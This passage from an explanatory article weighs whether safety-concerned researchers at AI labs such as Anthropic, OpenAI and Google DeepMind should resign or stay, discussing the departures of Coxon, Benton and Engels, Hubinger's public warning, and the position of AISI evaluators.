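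The main argument for staying, which Coxon heard at Anthropic, is that a responsible company has to build powerful AI first. He called it an arrogant gamble to accept the race and trust one's own ability to control the result. His objection applies most strongly to people who make models more powerful. A safety researcher can accept his objection and still stay, reasoning that someone needs to find flaws in the models the company will build anyway.

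Evan Hubinger, for example, stayed at Anthropic despite his public warning about extinction. As head of alignment science, he can influence how Anthropic studies and trains its models. If he left and a less worried person replaced him, the company might become less careful. If everyone with his concerns left, the remaining staff would be less likely to object to risky decisions.

Staying is only useful if managers act on the concerns staff raise, and Kokotajlo concluded that OpenAI's leaders did not. A researcher can also keep postponing resigning because the next model always seems too important to miss, and may end up helping the company do what they had hoped to prevent.

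#### What a departure changes

The effect of a resignation depends on the person's job and on who replaces them. If one of a lab's 100 capability researchers left to join a five-person safety group elsewhere, the lab would lose 1% of its capability staff and the safety group would grow by a fifth. GovInsider says more generally that many more people work on frontier capabilities than on preventing catastrophe, so moving from the first to the second could be valuable.

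Benton and Engels already worked on safety, so the field did not grow at first when they left Anthropic and Google DeepMind for METR. It would grow if the labs trained newcomers to replace them, but not if they hired specialists from METR or AISI. The labs can afford to recruit, but a new team leader would need time to learn what Benton knew about Anthropic's models and people.

Coxon's departure mattered mainly because of what he said. Anthropic could probably hire another pretraining researcher, but no earlier resignation over AI had drawn so much attention. Later resignations may get less attention because the public has already heard the argument.

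Staff can also warn the public without resigning. AJ Bell's report on the questions to Burnham in the Commons cited Hubinger's warning, and he was still working at Anthropic. However, he had written it in reply to Coxon, and might not have done so that day if Coxon had stayed. The OpenAI researcher who doubted that slowing down would be enough also published a warning without announcing a resignation.

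AISI's evaluators face a different choice, because they do not build the models and are hard to replace. If one leaves, the government loses part of its small capacity to test AI. That is a strong reason to stay, but it could also make an exhausted evaluator feel unable to take the time off she needs.
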